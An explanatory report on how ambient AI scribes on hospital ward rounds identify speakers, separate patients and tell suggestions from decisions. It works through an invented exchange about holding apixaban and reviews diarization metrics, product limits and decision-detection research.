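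On the invented round, if the system merged the resident and the attending physician into one speaker, the exchange would look like one doctor suggesting apixaban and then changing their mind. The system would probably still record the plan to hold the drug. Splitting the attending physician into two speakers could do more damage, because "Hold today" would then seem to come from someone unknown.

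### From a voice to a person

Diarization normally assigns speaker letters afresh for each recording. To link a letter to a person, a hospital can ask staff to enrol by recording a voice sample in advance. The software then compares every voice on the round with the stored samples. This works best for a stable team. Residents rotate, students come for a few weeks, and the cardiologist may visit the ward once a month, so the system needs to be able to report that a voice matches none of the samples instead of choosing the nearest match. Staff also have to agree to enrolment (discussed in a later section).

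Alternatively, everyone can wear a microphone, perhaps on a badge. The software assigns speech to the person whose microphone picked it up most strongly, so it hardly needs to compare voices. A microphone near the mouth also copes much better with quiet speakers and with people talking over each other. But everyone whose speech might matter has to wear one, keep it charged and avoid taking a colleague's by mistake. A badge that reports only its location can narrow the choice to the people at the bedside, but it can't show which of them spoke.

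The simplest method is to infer roles from the words. A language model might infer that the person presenting overnight results is the resident and that the person asking about creatinine and doses is the pharmacist. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes something similar for city council meetings, where a model classifies each speaker using examples that include other speakers from the same meeting. Council meetings are probably easier, since people tend to speak in turn and often say who they are, while colleagues on a ward round seldom introduce themselves.

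Inferring roles from words can also be circular. Suppose the software labels a speaker as the attending physician because the speaker sounds decisive, and then treats the remark as a decision because the attending physician made it. The label adds no information, and the software would mistake any resident who sounded confident for the attending physician. An enrolled voice or a personal microphone is much better evidence of the speaker's role, because it doesn't depend on how the speaker phrased the remark.

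*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how ambient scribes work, points out that a scribe can get the words right but the speaker wrong, so that a clinician's question is recorded as a patient's statement. On a round, the nurse's "So hold it today?" could be recorded as an instruction from the attending physician. That would be harmless here, because the attending physician agreed. If the nurse had asked "So restart it today?" and the attending physician had said no, the same mistake would support an order that the physician never gave.

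### What the error rate measures

Researchers usually score these systems by diarization error rate, which is

(missed speech + false speech + speech given to the wrong speaker) / total speech time

False speech is noise or silence that the software marks as speech. Suppose a recording contains 600 seconds of speech. The software misses 30 seconds, marks 12 seconds of noise as speech, and attributes 48 seconds to the wrong person. The errors add up to 90 seconds, and 90/600 is 15%.

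This measure counts every second equally, which is the main problem with using it for ward rounds. If "Hold today" takes two seconds and the software attributes it to the resident, the error rate rises by a third of one percentage point. A system could score 0.3%, far better than any published result discussed here, and still attribute the decisive remark to the wrong person. The 48 seconds in the example could be 24 short decisions or one long stretch of small talk.

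Some scoring schemes give short remarks even less weight by ignoring a fraction of a second around each change of speaker, because human annotators can't mark the exact boundary. If a scheme ignores a quarter of a second at each end, a two-second remark counts as only a second and a half. *Indic DiarBench* (2026), a comparison of transcription services in Indian languages, allowed no such margin and included overlapping speech. It also reported a word-level error rate that penalises attributing words to the wrong speaker, which is closer to what a note-writing program needs.

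A second measure, the Jaccard error rate, is the average of the speakers' individual error rates, so someone who talks for six seconds counts as much as someone who talks for six minutes. Suppose five people share the 600 seconds and the software attributes all six seconds of the pharmacist's speech to the resident. The diarization error rate rises by one percentage point, but the pharmacist's 100% error adds 20 points to the Jaccard error rate.

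*Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* reports a test of pyannote, a widely used diarization program, against three research assistants' detailed annotations of seven complete council meetings. The diarization error rate was 7.6%, but the Jaccard error rate was 21.9%. The most likely reason for the gap is that the program did worse on people who said little. On a ward round, those people include the pharmacist, the nurse and sometimes the attending physician.

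Neither measure accounts for whether an error mattered. A more useful test for a listening agent would count how many of the remarks that settled, changed or blocked a plan were attributed to the right person.

### Results from meetings and simulations

Nobody appears to have published a diarization error rate for real ward rounds. The current figures come mostly from meetings, online video and conversations recorded for research.

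*Benchmarking Diarization Models* (Lanzendörfer, Grötschla and colleagues, 2025) tested five systems that work out who spoke when, using 196.6 hours of audio in several languages, including English, Mandarin and Spanish. The commercial system PyannoteAI did best, with an error rate of 11.2%, and the open-source DiariZen had a rate of 13.3%. Missed speech caused most of the errors, followed by confusion between speakers, especially in recordings with many speakers.

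*Who Said What, and Will It Be Remembered?* (2026) gives higher figures, from meetings, and splits them by type of error. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures for clean audio, shows how much of the detected speech each system attributed to the wrong person.

| System | Total error | Missed speech | Wrong speaker | Wrong speaker, as a share of speech caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
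| DiariZen md-v2 | 18.3% | 11.0% | 5.7% | 6.4% |
| Pyannote Community-1 | 30.4% | 19.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Nova-3 | 42.0% | 34.1% | 7.5% | 11.4% |
| Universal-3 Pro | 42.6% | 38.3% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe Diarize | 43.1% | 30.7% | 12.0% | 17.2% |
| Scribe v2 | 44.1% | 38.7% | 5.3% | 8.6% |

The bottom four are hosted services that developers pay to use. Their totals are very high, but much of the missed speech comes from how they present their output. They attach speakers to words or segments, so the scoring can count short silences between words as missed speech, and they usually put simultaneous talk into a single line. Judged by the last column, Universal-3 Pro is about as good at telling people apart as DiariZen, although its total error is more than twice as high. A hospital that compared products on the total alone could easily choose the wrong one. Even at the best figure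 in the last column, about one second in sixteen of the captured speech is attributed to the wrong person.

The standard test recordings also differ from a ward round. *Neural Multichannel Distant Speaker Diarization with Heavy-tailed Source Separation Model* (2026) describes three collections that researchers use for speech recorded at a distance. Two are of meetings with two to five people and a ring of eight microphones on the table. The third is of dinner parties with four people and six recording devices around them. A ward team is often larger, and its members stand, turn away and walk off. There may be only one phone to record them all.

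The live-diarization tests include larger groups, with up to 28 speakers in online video, but those recordings have the least overlapping speech of the nine test sets. The sets with the most overlap are recordings of meetings, nearly all with four people or fewer. A children's round with twenty staff could have both many speakers and a lot of overlap, and good results on each separately don't guarantee good results on the two together.

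The hospital evidence is thinner and mostly simulated. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, Google's NotebookLM transcribed conversations between a medical student and a person playing a patient. It attributed 2.2% of words to the wrong speaker and made, on average, five turn-taking errors per conversation that changed the meaning. In a comparison of recordings of different quality, better audio reduced misattributed words from 1.5% to 0.7% and turn-taking errors that changed the meaning from about four per conversation to one. These are good results, but the system had only two speakers to tell apart.

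A simulated handoff from the operating room to intensive care is closer to a round, because several clinicians discuss one patient. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback*, researchers built an assistant that listened to such handoffs and matched what people said to a checklist. They traced most errors to medical terms and to differences in how clearly people spoke. The assistant also made more transcription errors with the trainees in the simulation than in the researchers' earlier error analysis. But it only had to detect whether the team mentioned each item, so it didn't need to know who was speaking.

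The evidence from real patients doesn't settle the matter either. Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, studied Singapore General Hospital's in-house scribe, which labels each word by speaker and language. They observed 78 outpatient consultations with the scribe and measured time saved and eye contact, but not whether the labels were right.

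### What a ward does to the sound

Microsoft's *Transparency whitepaper* on Dragon Copilot lists background noise, overlapping speech and poorly represented accents as possible causes of transcription errors. Its *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)* (2025) advises staff to turn down the television or close the door, but a team in a corridor or a six-bed bay may not have a door to close.

A speaker's distance from the microphone also affects how clearly they are recorded. *Challenges of developing a digital scribe to reduce clinical documentation burden*, from 2019, noted that clinicians and patients rarely face the microphone, because of where they sit and the clinician's need to examine the patient. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then, but people still turn away. On a round, the phone is likely to be in the resident's hand or pocket, so the resident's voice will be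 the clearest on the recording and a soft-spoken pharmacist at the back will be the faintest. If the software misses "check the dose", its record of the disagreement about apixaban will leave out an open question.

Masks muffle the higher frequencies, which help to distinguish consonants and, to some extent, voices. They also create a mismatch if staff enrolled their voices without a mask. Accents and dialects affect the words themselves. In *Three Ambient Listening Systems in Simulated Dutch-Language Multispeaker and Multidialect Clinical Encounters*, all three systems produced usable summaries in most scenarios, but scenarios with regional dialect generally scored lower and varied more. Those scores were for the summaries, so they don't measure how often the software mixed up the speakers.

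A second team talking at the next bed is harder to filter out than a rattling trolley, because their speech is also clear, clinical and full of drug names and doses. Diarization may correctly label the voice as a new speaker but not show that the speaker belongs to another team. Enrolment helps only partly, because the hospital may have enrolled that doctor too. A personal microphone or a location badge would help more.

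A live system also has to decide who is speaking when somebody joins midway. If a cardiologist arrives at the fourth patient, the system has to judge from the first few words whether this is a new person or somebody it has already labelled. If it guesses wrong, it treats the cardiologist and a colleague as one speaker. The cardiologist's first sentence is most at risk, and on a busy round it may be all the advice they give.

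### "Mm-hm" and "uh-uh"

If the attending physician had been in more of a hurry, they might have answered "So hold it today?" with "mm-hm". Colleagues would treat this as settling the question, just as they would "Hold today". Researchers call such sounds non-lexical, meaning they aren't dictionary words, and speech recognition has been very bad at them.

The systematic review *The impact of using AI-powered voice-to-text technology for clinical documentation* summarises a 2023 study in which two graduate students re-enacted 36 primary care consultations and researchers ran the recordings through speech recognition from Google and Amazon. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

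| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| All words | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Non-lexical sounds | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Non-lexical sounds that carried clinical information | 94.7% | 98.7% |

So the systems transcribed almost nine in ten words correctly but got almost all of the sounds that answered a clinical question wrong. They replaced these sounds with unrelated words, left them out, or inserted ones that nobody had made. These errors barely affect the overall error rate because the sounds make up so little of the talk.

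These were one-to-one consultations, re-enacted by two people, and the review dates the work to November 2021. Current systems may well do better, but many transcription tools still remove hesitations and fillers to make the text easier to read, which could also delete an answer such as "mm-hm". *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a scoping review from 2026, cites the same tests and reports related weaknesses. Systems often got short common words and numbers wrong, and commercial systems misheard or invented filler words more often for Black speakers. If the same pattern holds for "mm-hm", Black clinicians' agreement will be missing from transcripts more often than other clinicians'.

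If the software drops an "mm-hm" that answered a question, the transcript shows the question as unanswered, and a cautious system can treat the matter as open. But if the software transcribes the "mm-hm" as "no", the transcript contains a refusal that nobody gave. A nod always leaves the question unanswered in the transcript, because a microphone can't record it.

### What the products label

Microsoft publishes more detail than most vendors about how its transcripts mark speakers. According to its *Transparency whitepaper*, Dragon Copilot is reliable with up to two speakers. The software identifies the clinician as the primary speaker and groups everybody else together. What the user sees depends on the product and language.

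| Product and language | Speakers in the transcript |
|---|---|
| Dragon Copilot for physicians, English | Clinician and patient by name; a third person as "Unknown" |
| Dragon Copilot for physicians, Spanish | One block of text without speakers |
| Dragon Copilot for physicians, multilingual setting | One block of text without speakers |
| DAX Copilot, Spanish | Each speaker's turn |
| Dragon Copilot for nurses, English or US Spanish | Nurse as "user", anyone else as "other" |

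The first two rows come from the physicians' user guide that Microsoft published in September 2025. The multilingual setting covers 58 languages besides English and Spanish, according to Microsoft's *Configure your settings*. Microsoft's *Record multilingual conversations* confirms that these transcripts don't show who is speaking and warns that the notes may be less accurate. Microsoft's *Capture Spanish in DAX Copilot* describes separate turns for Spanish in DAX Copilot, so the two products differ, or did when the guides were written.

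Microsoft's *View your recording transcript (nursing)* describes the speaker labels for nurses. In the hospital record, the nurse's words appear in blue, and those of the patient, family and caregivers all appear in grey. Words in either colour can supply values for the nurse's charts, which makes sense when a nurse asks about pain and either the patient or a daughter answers.

A two-speaker system doesn't suit a ward round. If the resident recorded the apixaban exchange with one, the resident would be one speaker, and the cardiologist, pharmacist, attending physician, nurse and patient would all be the other. That second "speaker" would advise restarting the drug, query the dose, refuse, ask whether to hold it and answer the question. A language model could still recover much of the plan, because the last few remarks all point towards holding the drug. This would be much harder if the attending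 physician had left after the fourth remark and the cardiologist had added, "I'd still restart it today."

Microsoft built Dragon Copilot for one member of staff with one patient, and states that it did not design the system for "multi-disciplinary team documentation in one session". A hospital that uses it to record ward rounds is therefore going beyond the intended use. According to Microsoft's *DAX Copilot FAQs* (2024), DAX Copilot treats everyone who supplies the patient's history equally. That is reasonable for two parents describing a child's fever, but on a round it would give a student's guess the same weight as the attending physician's decision.

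### Which patient?

The products mostly rely on the user to divide the talk by patient. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot overview* for nurses tells them to find the patient in the record system before they start recording, and to stop recording afterwards. The app then groups the recordings by patient, according to Microsoft's *Get oriented with the Dragon Copilot experience for nurses*. On an adult round with nine patients, somebody who is also presenting cases would have to start and stop the recording at the right moments nine times.

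Recording the whole round at once is impractical. Microsoft limits a recording to 75 minutes, and adult rounds in the American timing study averaged 105. DAX Copilot transcribes anything said after the first 45 minutes but leaves it out of the summary. If a recording includes several patients, the summary covers them all, and the user has to copy each part into the right chart. Microsoft recommends one patient per summary and warns that software left running while the user walks about may pick up other conversations.

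Pausing the recording has its own risks. In the nurses' product, everything recorded after a pause joins the same transcript, so a nurse who pauses at one bed and resumes at the next without selecting the new patient mixes two patients' care. In DAX Copilot, an incoming call pauses the recording, and the user may have to restart it by hand. Residents' phones ring often during rounds, and if nobody notices the pause, the recording will miss the rest of that discussion and perhaps the next patient's as well.

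Software could look for the boundaries between patients on its own. A name, a bed number or "next is" often marks the move to a new patient, and so does a sudden change of topic, such as from pneumonia to a broken hip. Location badges could show when the team moves. The chart open on the computer is a poor clue, because the resident may still be entering orders for the last patient while the attending physician greets the next. Teams also go back to earlier patients when a result arrives or a nurse catches up with them in the corridor.

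The words often don't help, because people leave out what everyone present already knows. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* reports interviews with clinicians who used scribes in one-to-one consultations. One had learned to ask patients where "here" was, because "the microphone doesn't understand". Another had discussed weight loss and nutrition with a patient whose metastatic cancer they both knew about, and the note didn't mention the cancer. On a ward round, "her", "the same again" and "he can go too" rely on everyone having seen which patient the team was looking at.

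Suppose the team has just left a woman whose potassium is low and reached the bed of a woman with failing kidneys. The resident starts the new recording, looks at the phone and says, "Her potassium's back, it's low. Can we give her forty?" The attending physician says, "Yes." Both doctors mean the previous patient. The software may transcribe every word correctly, identify both speakers and recognise the "Yes" as a decision by someone authorised to make it, but still attach the order to the second woman's chart. The extra potassium could stop her heart, because failing kidneys clear it poorly.

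The software can catch this by checking the chart. If the second woman's latest potassium is normal or high, "it's low" contradicts her record, and the software should ask which patient the doctors meant before it drafts anything. The check works because the resident mentioned a result. "Restart her apixaban tomorrow" would pass the check if both women had a blood thinner on hold.

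## How can software tell a suggestion from a decision?

Even when the transcript, speaker names and chart are all correct, the wording of a remark is a poor guide to whether anyone has made a decision. "Let's maybe get a CT" (a detailed X-ray scan) sounds tentative, but if the attending physician says it at the end of a discussion, the resident will order the scan. "Start heparin" (a fast-acting blood thinner) sounds like a command, but a student may say it when the attending physician asks how to treat a clot in the lung. The answer is correct, but nobody should act on it if the patient in the bed has pneumonia and no clot.

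The same two words can have other meanings. A resident who says "they wanted to start heparin" is reporting another hospital's plan. "Start heparin and he'll bleed" is a warning. "Start heparin?" is a question, but it looks like an instruction in the transcript if the speech recognition leaves out the question mark. People tell these apart by what came before and after, and by whether the speaker has the right to decide, which Stevanovic calls deontic authority. Researchers have tried to get software to use some of these clues, first in recordings of meetings, then in written clinical notes, and recently with language models that read a whole discussion at once.

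### Decision detection in recorded meetings

The early work used the AMI Meeting Corpus, a public collection of about 100 hours of recorded meetings. In the relevant meetings, four people play a project manager, a marketing expert, an industrial designer and a user-interface designer on a design team. These meetings are very different from ward rounds, but the players do propose options, argue about them and settle on some.

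Hsueh and Moore (2007), in *What Decisions Have You Made*, looked for the utterances that carried decisions in 50 of these meetings. Annotators first wrote a summary of each meeting's decisions. Three other annotators then picked out about a tenth of everything said as a summary of the meeting, and linked each of those utterances to any decision it supported. Only 554 of roughly 37,400 utterances were linked to a decision, or about 11 of the 750 in an average meeting. Because decisions are so rare in talk, software that wrongly flags even a small share of the other utterances will produce more false finds than real ones.

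Researchers trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. It used the words, the sound of the speech, the topic and the context, including the speaker's role. Words were the most useful single source. In decision utterances, speakers favoured "we" over "I" and "you", named the subject more explicitly, and used fewer phrases such as "I don't think".

In the apixaban exchange, all three cues point to the wrong remark. The resident's rejected proposal, "We could restart apixaban today", has a "we", names the drug and contains nothing negative. The attending physician's decision begins with "Not", has no "we" and never names the drug. A program that learned its cues from design meetings might well mistake the proposal for the decision.

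The speaker's role was little help in finding decisions. The project manager produced 42.5% of the decision utterances, well above an equal share of 25%, but the other three people produced more than half. A classifier given only the contextual information found no decision utterances, and removing that information from the full classifier did not measurably hurt its performance. Role probably matters more on a ward, because an attending physician has far more authority than somebody playing a project manager, but it would be unwise to assume that software can find the decisions by tracking what the person in charge says.

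To score such systems, researchers use precision, the share of the software's finds that are correct, and recall, the share of the real decisions that it finds. They usually combine the two into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With all its cues, the classifier reached a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.54, which gives an F1 of 0.62. But it chose only among utterances that people had already picked for the summary. About one in eight of those concerned a decision, compared with one in seventy in the full transcripts. *Automatic Decision Detection in Meeting Speech* (Hsueh and Moore, 2008) built on the same models for a system that highlights decision talk, and the F1 reported for that later work is 0.35. People had removed nine-tenths of the talk before the earlier classifier was applied, which probably raised its score a lot.

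In *Modelling and Detecting Decisions in Multi-party Dialogue*, Fernández, Frampton and colleagues (2008) argued that a decision consists of several remarks, so software should look for those remarks first and then for the pattern they form. They labelled 17 of the AMI meetings with the scheme below. In their main example, the design team discusses whether a product powered by movement needs a backup. The last column is an attempt to apply the same labels to the apixaban exchange.

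| Label | What the remark does | Design meeting | Apixaban exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Introduces the matter to settle | "Are we going to have a backup?" | "We could restart apixaban today" |
| Resolution proposal | First puts forward the course that the team adopts | "maybe we could just go for the kinetic energy" | "Not before the scope" |
| Resolution restatement | Confirms or sums up the adopted course | "Okay, fully kinetic energy" | "Hold today" |
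| Agreement | Signals agreement with the adopted course | "Yeah", "Good" | "Hold today", in reply to the nurse |

The adopted proposal in the design meeting includes a "maybe", as does the remark about the CT scan. The labels also cover only the adopted proposal. The resident's remark gets a label because it opens the subject, but "I'd restart it, five twice a day" gets none because it supports a course the team rejected. Fernández and colleagues mention that they might later add a label for disagreement. Leaving out rejected options does little harm in a design team's minutes, but a listening agent has to recognise them because they are the source of false orders.

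The detector first used separate classifiers to score each utterance for each label. A second classifier then looked at those scores over about 25 utterances to judge whether the stretch contained a decision. This raised F1 to 0.58, from 0.50 for a simpler program that treated all decision-related remarks alike. When the researchers removed the agreement label, F1 fell to 0.52, so remarks like "yeah" help to show where a decision is, even though they carry almost no content. This is a problem for ward rounds, because speech recognition has handled "mm-hm" badly. On transcripts from speech recognition, which got roughly a quarter of the words wrong, the two-stage detector scored 0.51, barely ahead of the simpler program.

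The software is less useful than its F1 of 0.58 makes it look. Recall was 0.88 and precision 0.43, so more than half of the stretches it marked contained no decision. Each stretch was also 30 seconds long, enough to contain the whole apixaban exchange, so the software could mark that stretch correctly without showing whether the team chose to restart the drug or hold it.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers disagree about which utterances belong to a decision. Fernández and colleagues compared their labels with those of Hsueh and Moore for the same 17 meetings. Only 12% of the utterances that one group had marked as part of a decision were also marked by the other, which is worse than chance. The groups used different definitions, and labels based on a summary are unlikely to include somebody saying "yeah". But Fernández and colleagues also report that the two groups sometimes disagreed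 about where in the meeting a decision was being made.

These systems are now outdated, and current language models are much better at interpreting a "yeah" from its context. The labels are still useful for describing what software has to find, and the low precision shows that a program produces many false positives when it recognises decision-like talk without working out what the team chose.

### Certainty labels in clinical notes

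Written notes contain tentative plans too. A doctor may write that the patient stopped a drug last month, that the team will start one today or that they might consider one later. The Contextualized Medication Event Dataset (CMED) contains 500 clinical notes, in which annotators labelled about 9,000 drug mentions to capture these differences. A track of the 2022 n2c2 challenge, a public competition in processing clinical text, used the dataset.

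For each mention of a drug, annotators first recorded whether the note discussed a change to it. They labeled the mention "disposition" if it did, "no disposition" if it didn't, and "undetermined" if the reader would need more information (*Medical Data Augmentation via ChatGPT*, 2023). They then added further labels to the "disposition" mentions. The counts below combine the training and test figures in *Systematic Comparative Analysis of Large Pretrained Language Models* (2025) and *Contextualized Medication Information Extraction Using Transformer-based Deep Learning Architectures* (2023).

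| Question | Number of drug mentions |
|---|---|
| Does the note discuss a change? | No 6,586; yes 1,747; undetermined 679 |
| What is the change? | Start 699; stop 407; unique dose 373; increase 151; decrease 67 |
| When does it happen? | Past 917; present 626; future 174; unknown 30 |
| Who initiated it? | Physician 1,589; any other label 158 |
| How likely is it to happen? | Certain 1,457; any other label 290 |

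A listening agent has to answer similar questions. Nearly three-quarters of the mentions involve no change, so software that drafted an order for every drug mentioned would be wrong most of the time. Over half of the changes had already happened, like the increase in blood pressure medication in the DICTUM codebook.

A single sentence can also need two sets of labels. *Extracting Medication Changes in Clinical Narratives using Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) gives the example "Treat with Keflex 500 qid x 7 days", an instruction to take an antibiotic four times a day for a week. Annotators labelled it as a start in the present and a stop in the future. Similarly, "If the haemoglobin is stable tomorrow, restart then" would need one label for future time and another showing that the restart is less than certain.

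High scores on this dataset are easy to misread. In the test notes, 281 of the 335 changes were certain, so a program that always answered "certain" would be right 84% of the time but miss every tentative plan, the kind a listening agent most needs to recognise. *Medical Data Augmentation via ChatGPT* tried to expand the training material by having ChatGPT reword some of the notes' sentences while keeping their essential information. Rewording gives a program more ways of saying the same thing but no new examples of people who are undecided.

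CMED's labels also don't transfer directly to conversation. Annotators attached them to the mention of the drug rather than to the words that state the decision. In the apixaban exchange, the drug is mentioned only in the first remark, so every label would have to go there, even though the decision comes three remarks later. The "who initiated it" label is too coarse as well, since it puts the resident, the cardiologist and the attending physician in the same category. This rarely matters in a clinical note, because one person usually writes it after the discussion is over and leaves out most of what the team considered and dropped.

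### Language models that read the whole discussion

A large language model doesn't need a separate program for each label. A developer can give it the transcript, with speakers and turn numbers, and ask for every decision, who made it and which turns support it. This improves on counting words because the model reads the remarks together, so it can connect "Hold today" to a drug that somebody named five remarks earlier, and the "Not" to the proposal it rejects.

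The quality then depends heavily on what the developer asks for. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026), on evaluating the memory of AI agents, includes a prompt for extracting decisions, commitments and action items from business documents with several authors. The prompt defines three levels of confidence: high for something explicitly stated, medium for something discussed but not finalised, and low for something inferred. A separate level for unsettled matters is a good idea, but the scale mixes up how clearly somebody said something with whether the group settled it. A listening agent should record the two separately. "I'd restart it, five twice a day" is explicitly stated but not finalised, so it fits both high and medium. If the attending physician then settles the matter with a nod, the model can only infer the decision, so the scale would rate it low.

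Developers also have to define what counts as a decision in each setting. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) trains a language model to facilitate group chats, and its scoring rules penalise a message that declares a decision the group has not made. A listening agent should avoid the same error. But while most of the chat's time remains, the rules don't count quick agreement without reasons as a decision. On a ward round, answering "Continue the antibiotic?" with "Yes" is a decision, and the team doesn't have time to give reasons for each one. A model tuned on one kind of group could miss decisions in another, or record decisions that were never made.

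*Finding Common Ground* (2025) studied whether language models can detect agreement in decision conferences, where a facilitator helps a group work through a choice. Its experiments included simulated conferences. Simulation is common in this field because real meetings are private and someone has to label them by hand.

The largest recent example is *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers work for Otter.ai, which sells a meeting notetaker. They used language models to write 2,126 meetings at invented organisations, then turned the scripts into 570 hours of synthetic speech. The models generated each organisation's projects, decisions and tasks before the dialogue, so researchers can check software's answers against a known list. People shown a real and a synthetic excerpt side by side identified the synthetic one 56% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

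The researchers tested two systems on 238 of these meetings and measured how well they assigned each action item to the right person. A perfect score is 1.

| What the system had | OpenAI system, with GPT-5.5 | Gemini system |
|---|---|---|
| The meeting's audio | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| The audio and its own notes from earlier meetings | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| All of that, with voice samples, name lists, slides and emails | 0.69 | 0.63 |

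The columns can't be compared because the OpenAI system got partial credit for a partly matching name, while the Gemini system needed an exact match. Within each column, notes from earlier meetings made almost no difference to this score. The large gain came with voice samples and documents, which allowed the software to choose from known people instead of guessing a name. In one case the OpenAI system first gave "Bevan", then "Devin", and finally the correct name, Devon Ashby. For a ward, this suggests that today's staff list and voice samples will help more than a transcript of yesterday's round.

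Even with all the extra material, both systems lost about a third of the available score. And this is the easier half of the problem, since Porada and colleagues tested whether the software gave a task to the right person, not whether it could tell an agreed task from one that somebody merely floated. (The next section covers tests of orders in clinical conversations.)

### What happens when the plan changes halfway?

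A team can raise a plan, adopt it and drop it within two minutes, so the software has to update its interpretation as often as the team changes its mind. Research on chatbots suggests that language models are bad at this once they have committed to an interpretation.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems into pieces. One instruction asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long before he is ready for the snowball fight, then later reveals how fast he makes snowballs, how many he needs and that some melt. Across 15 language models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, performance was on average 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces than when the model received it all at once.

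When the researchers put the same pieces into one message as a list, the models kept 95% of their original performance. So most of the drop came from spreading the information over several turns, not from the rewording. The models tended to answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on their own earlier answers. They also gave too much weight to the first and last turns and too little to the middle ones, which is where "Not before the scope" appears in the apixaban exchange.

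How far this applies to a listening agent depends on when the software processes the conversation. The models in the experiment replied after every piece, so they could keep relying on an early answer. A scribe that reads the finished transcript is more like the models with the list, which did well. The warning is much more relevant to software that shows suggested orders during the conversation or keeps updating a draft as people speak.

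Waiting isn't a complete answer, though, because each piece in these tests added a detail and none contradicted another. On the invented round, the fourth remark cancels the first two, a situation the tests didn't include. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team later repeated the tests on newer models and found the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On programming tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%. Laban expects users who change their minds to cause steeper losses than the simulated users did. Models released since then may do better.

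*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes the original explanation, arguing that a tentative early answer isn't simply a mistake and that the simulated users were unusually passive, never correcting a wrong assumption. The objection is fair for a chatbot, because real users usually complain when they see a wrong answer, but it is weaker for a listening agent. Team members on a ward round are talking to each other, not looking at the software's working draft, so they behave much like the simulated users.

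Both groups found that restating the conversation helps. Intent Mismatch recovered a substantial part of the lost performance by rewriting the user's input before the model answered. In Laban and Hayashi's tests, GPT-4o scored 93 out of 100 with the full instruction and 59 when it was split across turns. Adding a final turn that repeated every piece raised the split score to 77, and repeating the earlier pieces at every turn raised it to 65. The gap may remain because the model's own wrong answers are still in the conversation. If so, a listening agent would do better to make its final pass over the transcript without its earlier drafts.

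He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, took the bookkeeping away from the language model. In their system, the model reads each remark and sorts it into one or more of eight types, such as observing, hypothesising, undermining, revising and resolving. An ordinary program then updates a map of the conversation. The map has four things in it:

- every claim, with a label of active, weakened, abandoned or resolved
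- which claims attack which others
- who has publicly committed to what
- what each claim depends on

When somebody withdraws a claim, the program follows the links to find every conclusion that depended on it. In one scenario the researchers wrote, a software team picks a tool for editing documents together, based on three assumptions about how people will use it, and one member dissents. The map records both the decision and the dissent. If one of the assumptions later proves false, the program should flag that decision but not an unrelated one about access rights.

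The researchers also tested the system on a benchmark in which 35 to 40% of a long stream of facts are later replaced and the system must give the current ones. On the simpler questions, accuracy across five language models rose from a range of 0.46 to 0.95 to a range of 0.94 to 0.98, and the weakest models gained the most. In those tests the system received the updates in a structured form, so it didn't have to identify them in ordinary language. It still beat a standard retrieval method when GPT-4o had to extract the updates from raw text. On a ward round, that extraction is the hard part. The program can trace what depends on "Not before the scope" without error, but only after the language model has correctly read the remark as a refusal of the resident's proposal.

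### A running list of proposals

A simpler version of the same idea would suit a ward round. The software could keep a list of everything anyone has proposed for the patient and update it after each remark. In this illustration, which is not a published system, each entry has an action, the speaker, one of five statuses, the turns that support that status, and the entry it replaces, if any. "Settled" and "conditional" mean the same as they did for decisions, and "raised" marks a proposal that nobody has settled or opposed. An entry is "opposed" if somebody has objected to it or decided against it, and "withdrawn" only if the person who proposed it has taken it back.

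After the first two remarks of the apixaban exchange, the list looks like this.

| Action | Speaker | Status | Turns | Replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart apixaban today | Resident | Raised | 1 | Nothing |
| Restart apixaban today, 5 mg twice daily | Cardiologist | Raised | 1, 2 | Resident's version, by adding a dose |

A system without such a list, reading only these two turns, would probably produce a suggested order for "apixaban 5 mg by mouth twice daily, starting today" and a line in the note saying that the team is restarting the drug on cardiology's advice. The mistake would be understandable, because in those turns a doctor made a proposal, a more senior doctor agreed and supplied the dose, and nobody objected. Fernández and colleagues' detector looked for much the same pattern.

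Software may have only two turns because it offers suggestions while people are still talking, a phone call paused the recording, or the attending physician was too far from the microphone. The list protects against this only because the cardiologist's agreement leaves the entry at "raised". For that, the system must identify the speaker as a consulting specialist giving advice.

The remaining remarks change the list as follows.

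1. The pharmacist's "His creatinine is up, so check the dose" adds an entry for checking the dose, with the status "raised". It doesn't oppose restarting the drug, so the cardiologist's entry stays as it is, but no apixaban order should go ahead with that dose until somebody deals with the query.

2. The attending physician's "Not before the scope" turns the cardiologist's entry from raised to opposed, and adds a settled entry to hold the drug. The next sentence, about the haemoglobin, adds a conditional entry to restart it tomorrow. The software has to carry the endoscopy over as a second condition, because the attending physician doesn't repeat it.

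3. The nurse's "So hold it today?" adds no entry. The software has to recognise that "it" is the apixaban and that the nurse is checking a plan, not proposing one.

4. The attending physician's "Hold today" confirms the settled entry, and "Repeat the haemoglobin at six" adds a new one.

The final list has everything that the draft needs and also keeps what the team turned down.

| Action | Speaker | Status | Turns | Replaces |
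|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart apixaban today | Resident | Opposed | 1, 4 | Nothing |
| Restart apixaban today, 5 mg twice daily | Cardiologist | Opposed | 2, 4 | Resident's version |
| Check the dose against kidney function | Pharmacist | Raised | 3 | Nothing |
| Hold apixaban today | Attending physician | Settled | 4, 5, 6 | Both proposals to restart today |
| Restart apixaban tomorrow, if the endoscopy is done and the haemoglobin is stable | Attending physician | Conditional | 4 | Nothing |
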